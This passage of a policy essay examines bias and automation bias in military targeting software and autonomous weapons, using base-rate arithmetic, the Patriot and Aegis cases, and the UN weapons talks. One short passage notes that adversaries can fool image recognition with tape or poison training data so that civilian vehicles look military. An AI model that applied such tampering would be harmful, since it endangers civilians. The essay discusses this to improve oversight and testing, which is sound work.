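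Secrecy partly explains the lack of measurements. Bode and Bhila write that there is no transparency about the data behind military systems or the assumptions in them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how biased the systems are, and defenders of autonomous weapons have no public evidence that the weapons are less biased than soldiers.

### Choosing how many civilians to flag

Even with perfect labels and sensible proxies, people would have to decide which errors to tolerate. In a hypothetical region of one million people, 10,000 are combatants. Software scores each person, and commanders set the threshold for flagging someone as a combatant. The figures below are invented.

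| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Combatants flagged | 9,000 (90%) | 7,000 (70%) |
| Combatants missed | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Civilians wrongly flagged | 9,900 (1%) | 990 (0.1%) |
| Share of flagged people who are combatants | 48% | 88% |

At the looser threshold, the software wrongly flags only one civilian in 100, but civilians outnumber combatants by 99 to one, so more than half of the people it flags are civilians.

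A single accuracy figure would hide this. The looser threshold classifies 98.9 per cent of the population correctly, but a program that never flagged anyone would classify 99 per cent correctly.

Moving from the stricter threshold to the looser one catches 2,000 more combatants and wrongly flags 8,910 more civilians, or about 4.5 civilians for each extra combatant. By the rule used for the missile battery, the looser threshold is better only if missing a combatant is more than about 4.5 times as bad as wrongly flagging a civilian. Software can estimate how many people each threshold will flag, but a person has to decide how bad each error is. The looser threshold may be sensible if a flag only prompts an analyst to take another look, but very few people would think so if an autonomous weapon attacked everyone it flagged. Israeli commanders reportedly made a choice of this kind when they accepted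 Lavender's error rate.

If nearly all civilians had left a battlefield and half of the people remaining were combatants, about 99 per cent of those flagged at the looser threshold would be combatants. A weapon running the same software could therefore kill almost only combatants at the front but mostly civilians in a city.

#### Errors that fall on one group

An average error rate can also hide differences between groups. Suppose 200,000 of the region's civilians are men of fighting age. At the looser threshold, the software might wrongly flag 8,000 of them (4 per cent) and only 1,900 of the other 790,000 civilians (0.24 per cent). The overall rate would still be 1 per cent, but civilian men of fighting age would be about 17 times as likely to be flagged as other civilians.

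This gap does not prove that the software is biased, because age and sex may be real evidence. If 9,500 of the 10,000 combatants are men of fighting age, knowing that someone is one of these men raises the probability that he is a combatant from 1 per cent to 4.5 per cent. It would be reasonable to take that into account, but a profile that treated every man of fighting age as a combatant would be wrong more than 95 per cent of the time. The software is biased if it gives a feature more weight than the facts support, and detecting this requires knowing how many men in the region are combatants.

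### Recognising targets in combat

Heller argues that identifying most lawful targets requires recognising objects and actions, which computers do well, rather than inferring what people are thinking. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target whatever he is thinking, and so is a civilian who is firing at troops or delivering ammunition to the front line.

Heller's figures on accuracy are less convincing. Software from a Chinese company, Malong Technologies, sorted photographs of consumer goods into a thousand categories with 94.78 per cent accuracy, about as well as people do. A security product called PatScan recognised certain types of weapon with nearly 95 per cent certainty. Neither figure comes from combat, where people hide and sensors get damaged, and 95 per cent may not be good enough anyway. In a region of a million people, 990,000 of them civilians, a weapon that was wrong about 5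 per cent of civilians would flag 49,500 of them. Recognition software has improved since Heller wrote in 2023, but a better score on photographs would still not show how a weapon performs in a war.

There is little public evidence from real conflicts. ARI reports that when American forces first used Maven's image-recognition software to monitor refugees in Ukraine, it was not useful, because its training data came mostly from Afghanistan. Developers then added satellite images of Ukraine. ARI got this account from a podcast and gives no accuracy figures from before or after the change.

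The drone maker estimates that automatic targeting overlooks most targets in Ukraine, but a drone that overlooks most tanks may still hardly ever attack a civilian car. Lavender searched databases, so its reported error rate is a poor guide to what a weapon's camera can recognise.

Enemies will also try to fool the software. ARI cites experiments in which a few pieces of tape on a stop sign made an image-recognition system classify it as a speed-limit sign. An enemy could also tamper with training data so that a system mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones. People are easy to deceive too. Heller points out that fighters have disguised themselves as civilians for centuries, which suggests that it sometimes works. But the tape would not fool most drivers, so a person and a machine checking the same target might catch some of each other's mistakes.

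#### Surrender and ambiguous behaviour

Surrender is a good test of Heller's argument because the law protects anyone who clearly expresses an intention to give up. Heller says a weapon has to recognise only a few accepted signals, such as laying down weapons and raising both hands, or leaving a shelter with a white flag. Experts at SIPRI's workshop replied that gestures of surrender vary between cultures. They also noted that surrender is rare, so software has few examples to learn from. Heller is right that the legal test is outward behaviour, but that behaviour can still be hard to recognise. A weapon also has to spare people who are too badly wounded to fight, and they may be unable to raise their hands.

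Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, describes a harder case in which two children are playing with toy guns near a soldier and their frightened mother runs towards them, shouting. Heller thinks a machine could probably tell a toy from a real gun, and might understand the mother's words better than a foreign soldier would. But he concedes that a person would be better at recognising a game if the guns look real and her words are unclear. He adds that a terrified soldier who has not slept for 36 hours might still get it wrong.

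Ramos gives a similar example from his experience of ground combat, in which a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Some of SIPRI's experts made the general point that the more a decision depends on interpreting human behaviour, the more room there is for bias.

The claim that software can match soldiers is most plausible for radars, ships and vehicles in open country, where few civilians are present and a target can be identified from its own features. It is least plausible for fighters without uniforms who live among civilians. Soldiers also make many of their worst mistakes in those cases, so they do not necessarily do better than software.

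### Errors that every copy repeats

Identical copies of a program will all make the same mistake when given the same input, whereas soldiers' mistakes tend to vary. Acheson (2025) similarly argues in *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI* that AI amplifies human bias because small groups write algorithms that many others use.

Suppose an army has 1,000 checkpoints in a region where men carry rifles at an annual festival. If the soldiers at each checkpoint independently have a 5 per cent chance of mistaking the festival for an attack, about 50 checkpoints will open fire. Now suppose that identical autonomous guns guard the checkpoints, and there is a 4 per cent chance that their software cannot recognise the festival. The guns will make fewer mistakes on average, 40 rather than 50, but there is a 96 per cent chance that none will fire and a 4 per cent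 chance that all 1,000 will.

An armed force might reasonably prefer soldiers to autonomous guns even though the soldiers make more mistakes on average, because a massacre at 1,000 checkpoints could do irreparable harm, such as starting a wider war. If soldiers opened fire at a few checkpoints, they could warn the others, whereas the autonomous guns might all fire within seconds.

The example exaggerates the difference because soldiers' mistakes are not independent either. Soldiers hear the same rumours, go through the same training and share many of the same prejudices. Copies of the software will not always agree, since each sees its target from a different angle. But shared faults do happen, as when two Patriot batteries mistook the same Navy jet for a missile.

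#### Whether software is easier to correct

Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that software is easier to improve because every copy is identical. Engineers can test a program in a million simulated scenarios without endangering anyone and fix any fault they find in every copy, whereas nobody can correct a prejudice in 100,000 soldiers overnight. This is probably the best argument for machines, because an army that learned from each mistake could keep reducing its error rate, while every new generation of soldiers has to be trained from the beginning.

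The army has to notice the mistake first, though. If a weapon kills a civilian and the report records a dead combatant, the error will look like a success. Harm also continues while engineers look for the fault:

wrongful attacks before repair = weapons × attacks per day × share of attacks affected × days until repair.

If 500 weapons each make four attacks a day and a fault makes one attack in 1,000 wrongful, the fault will cause two wrongful attacks a day. If the army takes 30 days to find and repair the fault, there will be 60 wrongful attacks.

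Somebody also has to decide that the repair is worth making. US Army tests had shown that the Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but developers had not fully fixed the problem when the war began. Newer systems may be harder to repair. ARI notes that engineers can trace why older systems such as the Patriot made a decision, because people wrote their rules, but even the designers of a machine-learning system may not be able to explain its decisions. Retraining such a system on images of the festival might fix one problem and create another, so engineers would also have to repeat the earlier tests.

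### A fair comparison

Heller complains that critics compare autonomous weapons with an ideal soldier who sees clearly and stays calm. He has a point, but his own comparison unfairly favors the machines, because he compares exhausted, frightened people with software that companies tested on photographs. A fair test would give people and machines the same cases, the same sensor data and the same instructions about how to weigh missing a combatant against killing a civilian.

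The cases would have to include surrendering and wounded people, civilians with rifles, jammed sensors, deliberate deception and places missing from the training data. The testers would need to know who was a combatant without relying on the labels the software learned from. Some of the soldiers should be tired and under stress, although no experiment can reproduce the fear of being killed. A third group should use the software as an adviser, because the best alternative to an autonomous weapon may be a soldier with a good decision-support system.

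The trial would have to be large. If one group wrongly attacked 2 per cent of civilians and the other 1 per cent, researchers would need about 2,300 civilian cases per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If the rates were 0.2 and 0.1 per cent, they would need about 23,500 per group. Software can process that many cases in an afternoon, but testing enough stressed soldiers would take far longer. The cases would also need to be varied, since 23,500 versions of the same street could all fail to reveal the same fault.

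Researchers should compare how many civilians autonomous weapons and soldiers attack when both identify the same share of combatants. Otherwise, a weapon could look safer than soldiers only because it had a stricter threshold for attacking. They should also report errors separately for groups such as young men and disabled people, and describe the worst cluster of errors as well as the average. Armed forces would still need to check the results against independent investigations of real attacks, because enemies adapt and testers cannot think of everything.

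If the weapon did better on all these measures, Heller's argument would hold for the targets and places in the trial. A weapon that did better against tanks in a desert might still do worse than soldiers in a crowded town. Even a complete success would not address objections based on dignity, or Shany and Shereshevsky's position that soldiers should remain free to spare lawful targets.

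## Training, interface design, procedures and rules against biased decisions

Soldiers will keep approving and supervising attacks until someone shows that machines judge better, so armed forces need ways to make human judgement more reliable. A supervisor can stop a wrong attack only if she has access to evidence against it, looks at that evidence, gives it enough weight, and acts before the weapon fires. In a hypothetical case where each step succeeds 70 per cent of the time once the previous steps have succeeded, she will stop 24 per cent of wrong attacks (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). A better display that raised only the first figure to 95 per cent would increase the total to 33 per cent, whereas raising all four to 90 per cent would increase it to 66 per cent. A single countermeasure may therefore achieve little.

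### Training with a machine that fails

Operators who have never seen a system fail tend to stop checking it. Instructors can counter this complacency by making the system fail during training. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, tried this with 24 people who used diagnostic software to keep a simulated technical system running. Those who had experienced failures in training checked the software's diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not fully. The result is encouraging, but the sample was small and the task did not involve decisions about lethal force.

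This training takes hours beforehand but adds no time to an attack. However, if instructors make one label in five wrong when the real figure is one in 100, trainees may learn to reject good advice. In *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, Coco (2023) warns that teaching people to distrust a machine can cause different accidents, and prefers teaching them to recognise its errors. A missile battery's crew, for example, would learn which aircraft its software confuses with missiles, and in what conditions.

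Crews also need retraining when the software changes. Kahn and colleagues describe how Boeing added the MCAS software to its 737 Max airliner without explaining it properly to pilots. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and American investigators found that pilots had not responded to the software as Boeing had assumed they would. If developers retrain a weapon's software on new images, what its operators have learned about its weaknesses may immediately be out of date.

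### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Reviewers who record their own judgement before seeing the machine's cannot anchor it on the machine's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's advice, wait for it, or ask for it. Participants relied less on wrong advice with these designs than with designs that simply showed an answer and an explanation. However, they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so an army that lets operators choose the interface they like best may get one that makes them more likely to follow wrong advice.

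Making a judgement before seeing a machine's answer does not stop people from changing their minds for bad reasons. Holbrook's participants gave their own answers first, but reversed most of them when a robot that answered at random disagreed. The method is also slow, because it requires a complete unaided judgement. At five minutes each, 1,000 targets would take one person 83 hours, and a missile crew with eight seconds could not use the method.

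Coco suggests a related safeguard, adapted from a proposal about criminal justice, that would require operators to explain in writing why they approved a machine's choice or did not veto it. This would force operators to look for reasons, but a tired operator may paste in a stock phrase. Since Maven already drafts legal justifications for strikes, operators could also submit text the system generated instead of their own reasons.

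### Displays, sources and explanations

A display can help reviewers give a recommendation the right weight by showing its uncertainty and source. If the file on the Minab school had shown the date of the imagery behind it, reviewers could have seen within seconds that the evidence was years old. A confidence figure is less useful unless someone has checked it against results, because a wrong figure will mislead reviewers more if they read it carefully.

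Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, gave people an AI's advice on tasks such as judging the tone of reviews, and found that adding explanations made them more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct. Software can give a fluent reason for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one, so a reviewer learns little from the existence of a reason. Data she can check herself, such as the track's altitude over the last minute, is more useful.

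Adding warnings does not necessarily help either. Kahn and colleagues describe the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the cockpit produced so many alerts that the pilots struggled to recognise that the aircraft had stalled. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars to add more prominent alerts for inattentive drivers. Drivers could ignore some of the changes, and American regulators opened a new investigation four months later.

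Designers can also limit what a machine or its user may do. Airbus builds its airliners with hard limits that pilots cannot exceed, whereas Boeing prefers soft limits, which warn pilots but can be overridden. Kahn and colleagues think either approach can work if the manufacturer applies it consistently and explains it. A missile battery with a hard limit might refuse to fire into an airline corridor. That protects passengers even if the operator is barely alert, but it could also protect an enemy missile flying through the corridor, and it depends on an accurate map.

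### Planted errors and second reviewers

People are bad at finding things that rarely appear. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, observers searching images for a target missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one in 100 did. A reviewer looking for mistakes by software that is nearly always right faces the same difficulty. Airports address this by inserting images of weapons into scans of real luggage. An armed force could add known mistakes to the list of proposed targets, as long as it ensured that they were never sent to a weapon.

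Planted errors can also be used to measure how often a reviewer accepts a wrong target, which cannot be worked out from her overall approval rate. This takes time, because a reviewer who would accept 14 per cent of errors still has about a 5 per cent chance of catching 20 in a row (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05), so 20 catches do not completely rule out that rate. Ruling out a rate of 5 per cent with the same confidence takes 59 catches in a row, or about five hours at five minutes each. Reviewers may also learn to catch the kinds of mistakes that planners plant but still miss others.

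A second reviewer roughly doubles the time spent on each target. The second review helps most if the reviewer doesn't know the first reviewer's decision and works from different evidence, such as recent public sources in the case of the Minab school. To save time, a commander could require independent second reviews only for strikes near civilians, though this depends on knowing where the civilians are.

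### Limits on volume and tempo

None of these measures works if reviewers have no time. Before a target list exists, a commander can reverse the earlier calculation of review time to work out how many targets the staff can handle. Twenty people working 12 hours a day can review 480 targets a day at half an hour each, or 240 if each target needs two reviews. At the first rate, they would have needed just over two days to review the 1,000 targets that American forces struck on the first day of the Iran war.

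A limit will cause delays, during which some targets will move and some enemy weapons will fire. It makes more sense for planned strikes on buildings than for defence against missiles, where waiting a few minutes could kill the people the battery protects. No experiment described here tests such limits in military targeting. The case for them rests on the arithmetic and on Coco's review of evidence that automation bias is more common among people managing several tasks or machines. Armed forces would also have to log how long each review took. Such logs could have settled the dispute over whether Israeli officers spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets.

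### How the Army and the Navy set the default

An organisation also influences reliance through the setting it treats as normal. In a battery that fires unless someone objects, a distracted operator allows a wrong shot. In one that waits for approval, the same distraction lets a missile through. Kahn and colleagues compare the US Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, the combat system on the Vincennes, because the two machines can do much the same things:

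| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| **Identifying a track** | By hand or automatically | By hand, or with three automatic functions that crews can switch on separately |
| **Crew orders each shot** | Semi-automatic mode | "Auto SM" |
| **System fires unless stopped** | Automatic mode | "Auto-Special" |
| **Normal practice** | Guidance from 2002 made automatic mode the default | Several qualified sailors help identify a track, and can do so by hand even in an autonomous mode |
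| **Training** | Fixed drills that encouraged trust in the system | A 1991 manual warned that identification equipment might malfunction |

Under the Navy manual, when an aircraft gives no friendly reply, crews are to get as many air units as possible to look at it. This is sound advice because the other crews may see something the ship's equipment has missed. But it takes time, and if time is short, the crew is to assume the aircraft is hostile. The Navy's greater emphasis on people therefore does not always make it slower to fire.

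Kahn and colleagues conclude that organisations can build automation bias into the way they use a machine, and that a preference for human decisions carries risks too. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the Vincennes's shootdown of an airliner in 1988 support both points. Their comparison of the US Army and Navy cannot show which approach kills fewer people by mistake, because it gives no error rates and the two services defend against different mixes of threats. The 1991 manual is poor evidence of how the Vincennes crew had trained, because it appeared three years after the shootdown.

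### Checking the decision to build

Officials deciding whether to build a weapon have months, so they can use slower checks such as red teams. A red team is a group that tries to defeat the weapon or find flaws in the case for it. A few weeks of its work might expose overconfidence or a worst-case guess about a rival. It works less well if everyone knows its members are only playing a part. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, found that people who really disagreed prompted more original thinking than people the researchers had told to disagree.

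Independent testing is also meant to reduce this overconfidence. Testers should not work for people whose careers depend on the weapon. They also need the power to delay it, because the Patriot's faults were found before 2003 but not fully fixed.

Exchanges between rivals can correct exaggerated fears. In the earlier example of two states and a drone, building made sense only if the officials' estimate was above one third, so reliable information that lowered it from 40 to 30 per cent would have changed their decision. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for their navies' encounters at sea. Horowitz and Scharre (2021), in *AI and International Stability*, propose a similar agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems.

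Such exchanges take months or years, and a rival may lie. Exchanges about autonomy would be the most useful but are also the hardest, because autonomy depends on software that states want to keep secret. At the UN talks in September 2026, Turkey asked negotiators to record its view that nothing in their report required states to share source code or training data, according to a UN transcript.

### Meaningful human control and a ten-second veto

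The British campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The phrase means that a person must have enough understanding, time and power to decide whether to attack. US Directive 3000.09 instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", without defining what level is appropriate.

If a supervisor has ten seconds to veto a missile battery's shot, and needs two to notice the alert, three to find the track and two to press the button, she has three left to decide. She has the power to stop the shot and may understand the system well, but three seconds is too short to call a nearby airport or ask another crew what it sees. She has too little time to meet the standard of meaningful human control unless all the evidence she needs is already in front of her.

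The American phrase is easier to satisfy. A commander could argue that he exercised the appropriate judgement when he chose the site and the target profile, and that the veto is an extra precaution. This argument is good on a remote island with no civil aviation and bad beside an airport, but even there a critic would struggle to prove that the commander had broken the directive, because it sets no minimum. The same flexibility lets a crew survive a saturation attack that would kill them if they had to approve every shot.

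The two standards differ less if control can happen before the weapon picks its target. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair of the UN talks asked states whether "context-appropriate human judgement and control" could take that indirect form. If it can, the decisions about site, profile and duration matter more than the ten seconds. Otherwise, states would have to ban or slow down many air defences they already use. Either standard would be easier to apply if it included a measurement, such as the share of simulated airliners that supervisors save within ten seconds.

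### What existing rules ask for

Directive 3000.09 deals with biased reliance mostly through testing, training and design. Besides its rules on interfaces, it requires weapons to complete their attacks within the time and area that commanders intend, and to stop or prompt an operator for further input if they cannot. This requirement still helps when the operator has stopped paying attention.

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. The declaration calls on states to train the people who use or approve military AI well enough to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. It is not legally binding, and each state decides what training is enough.

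The European Union's AI Act is more demanding, but it excludes AI used exclusively for military purposes. It says that people who oversee high-risk systems must be able to remain aware of automation bias. For some systems that identify people by their faces or bodies, it also generally requires two people to verify a match separately before the user, such as a police force, acts on it. The Act does not require either safeguard when an army uses similar software to choose whom to kill.

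### The UN talks

Negotiators in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons considered explicitly requiring measures to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". The wording appears in the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a draft from the convention's group of experts. The draft listed automation bias separately from bias in data sets, which is right, since better data would not stop an operator from trusting a label too much.

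The group's chair told a later United Nations meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). But Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened it. Negotiators removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethics, and the design and development of the weapons. Human Rights Watch had urged them to keep the draft's provisions on bias. Its list of the cuts does not include automation bias, but that is weak evidence that the clause on it survived.

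Losing the provision on predictability matters for human judgement because an operator cannot match her trust to a system whose behaviour she cannot predict. In late August, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had called that provision essential. The chair had already softened another passage on 3 September, explaining that understanding "is difficult to ensure" and that the text now required only that "it can be understood". The United Nations' transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) does not make clear what "it" refers to. If "it" means the weapon, a state could comply by supplying a clear manual, even if nobody on duty had read it.

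Some states also objected to a strong reading of human control. Turkey said references to human control set no new legal standard and should not require constant, direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. An opinion piece reposted by Formosa Deportiva claims that American and Russian lawyers weakened a provision requiring people to review AI-developed targets before a strike. Human Rights Watch does not mention this, so the claim needs confirmation.

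The November review conference gave the experts two more years, and they will also recommend whether their instrument should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said that the path to a binding treaty was "still open", according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reported that about 100 countries had wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a rule.

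### When a biased operator commits a crime

Rules can also make operators liable to punishment. Coco imagines a drone that mistakes a civilian car for a military vehicle. Its operator trusts the drone and either approves the attack or fails to veto it. Whether the operator has committed a war crime depends mainly on what the law requires them to have known or intended.

The International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge for a conviction. To convict the operator of deliberately attacking civilians, prosecutors would have to show that she knew the people in the car were civilians and meant to attack them. If automation bias led her to honestly believe the machine's output, she made a mistake of fact, lacked that knowledge and can be acquitted. Her belief does not have to be reasonable, although judges may suspect that a very unreasonable belief was not honest.

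Other courts and national laws can set a lower standard. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness, which covers someone who foresees that a result may happen and accepts the risk. Under a negligence standard, it is enough that she took an unjustifiable risk that a reasonable person in her position would have avoided. The table applies these tests to three operators, assuming that prosecutors can prove the rest of the crime:

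| The operator's state of mind | Intent and knowledge | Recklessness | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| She never doubted the machine | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty if a reasonable person would have checked |
| She saw that it might be wrong and accepted the risk | Probably not guilty | Probably guilty | Guilty if the risk was unjustifiable |
| She knew the car was civilian and wanted to attack it | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |

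The first operator resembles someone with the weak form of automation bias, who never looks at the contrary evidence. The strong form is harder to classify, because an operator who sees that evidence may realise she is taking a risk, or may trust the computer so much that she thinks there is no risk.

Prosecuting the operator's commander instead may not work. Commanders can be responsible for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, but if the operator lacked the required state of mind, there may be no underlying crime. Some scholars would treat the weapon's unlawful act as enough to hold the commander responsible, though Coco finds no support for this in practice or case law so far.

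Coco suggests that lawmakers consider a separate offence based on negligence, or even strict liability, with lighter sentences than for intentional crimes. This might encourage operators to check more carefully, but the experiments on accountability gave mixed results. Strict liability requires no guilty state of mind, so it would also punish the supervisor who had three seconds to think and did everything she could. Negligence is fairer to her because the court would have to ask what a reasonable person could have done in that time.

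### Whether rules can rely on supervisors

Most of these rules assume that a person will notice when a machine is wrong, but the experiments cast doubt on that. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) reviewed 41 such policies in civilian government. He argues that people often cannot provide the oversight the policies require, and that nominal oversight can make a flawed system look acceptable. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots calls automation bias a threat to meaningful human control, and believes that many of the more complex systems could never be under such control.

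Defenders of supervision can reply that results varied widely across the experiments and that supervisors did not always fail. West Point cadets rarely followed wrong advice when they could check it against a picture, and officials caught the false report about the Chinese ship before anyone boarded it. A rule could therefore require an armed force to prove, in tests with planted errors and realistic time limits, that its supervisors stop a stated share of wrong attacks. This answers Green only if the force cannot use the weapon until it has that proof. The force would also need to repeat the tests whenever the software, the workload or the battlefield changed.

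Other limits do not depend on an alert supervisor. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a day and then returns to its normal route. A weapon sent to attack the bus could hit it after it has returned to civilian use, but a tank seldom becomes a civilian object that quickly. A weapon restricted to tanks could still mistake a tractor for one. The people who choose where it operates may underestimate how many tractors are there, but they have more than ten seconds to check.
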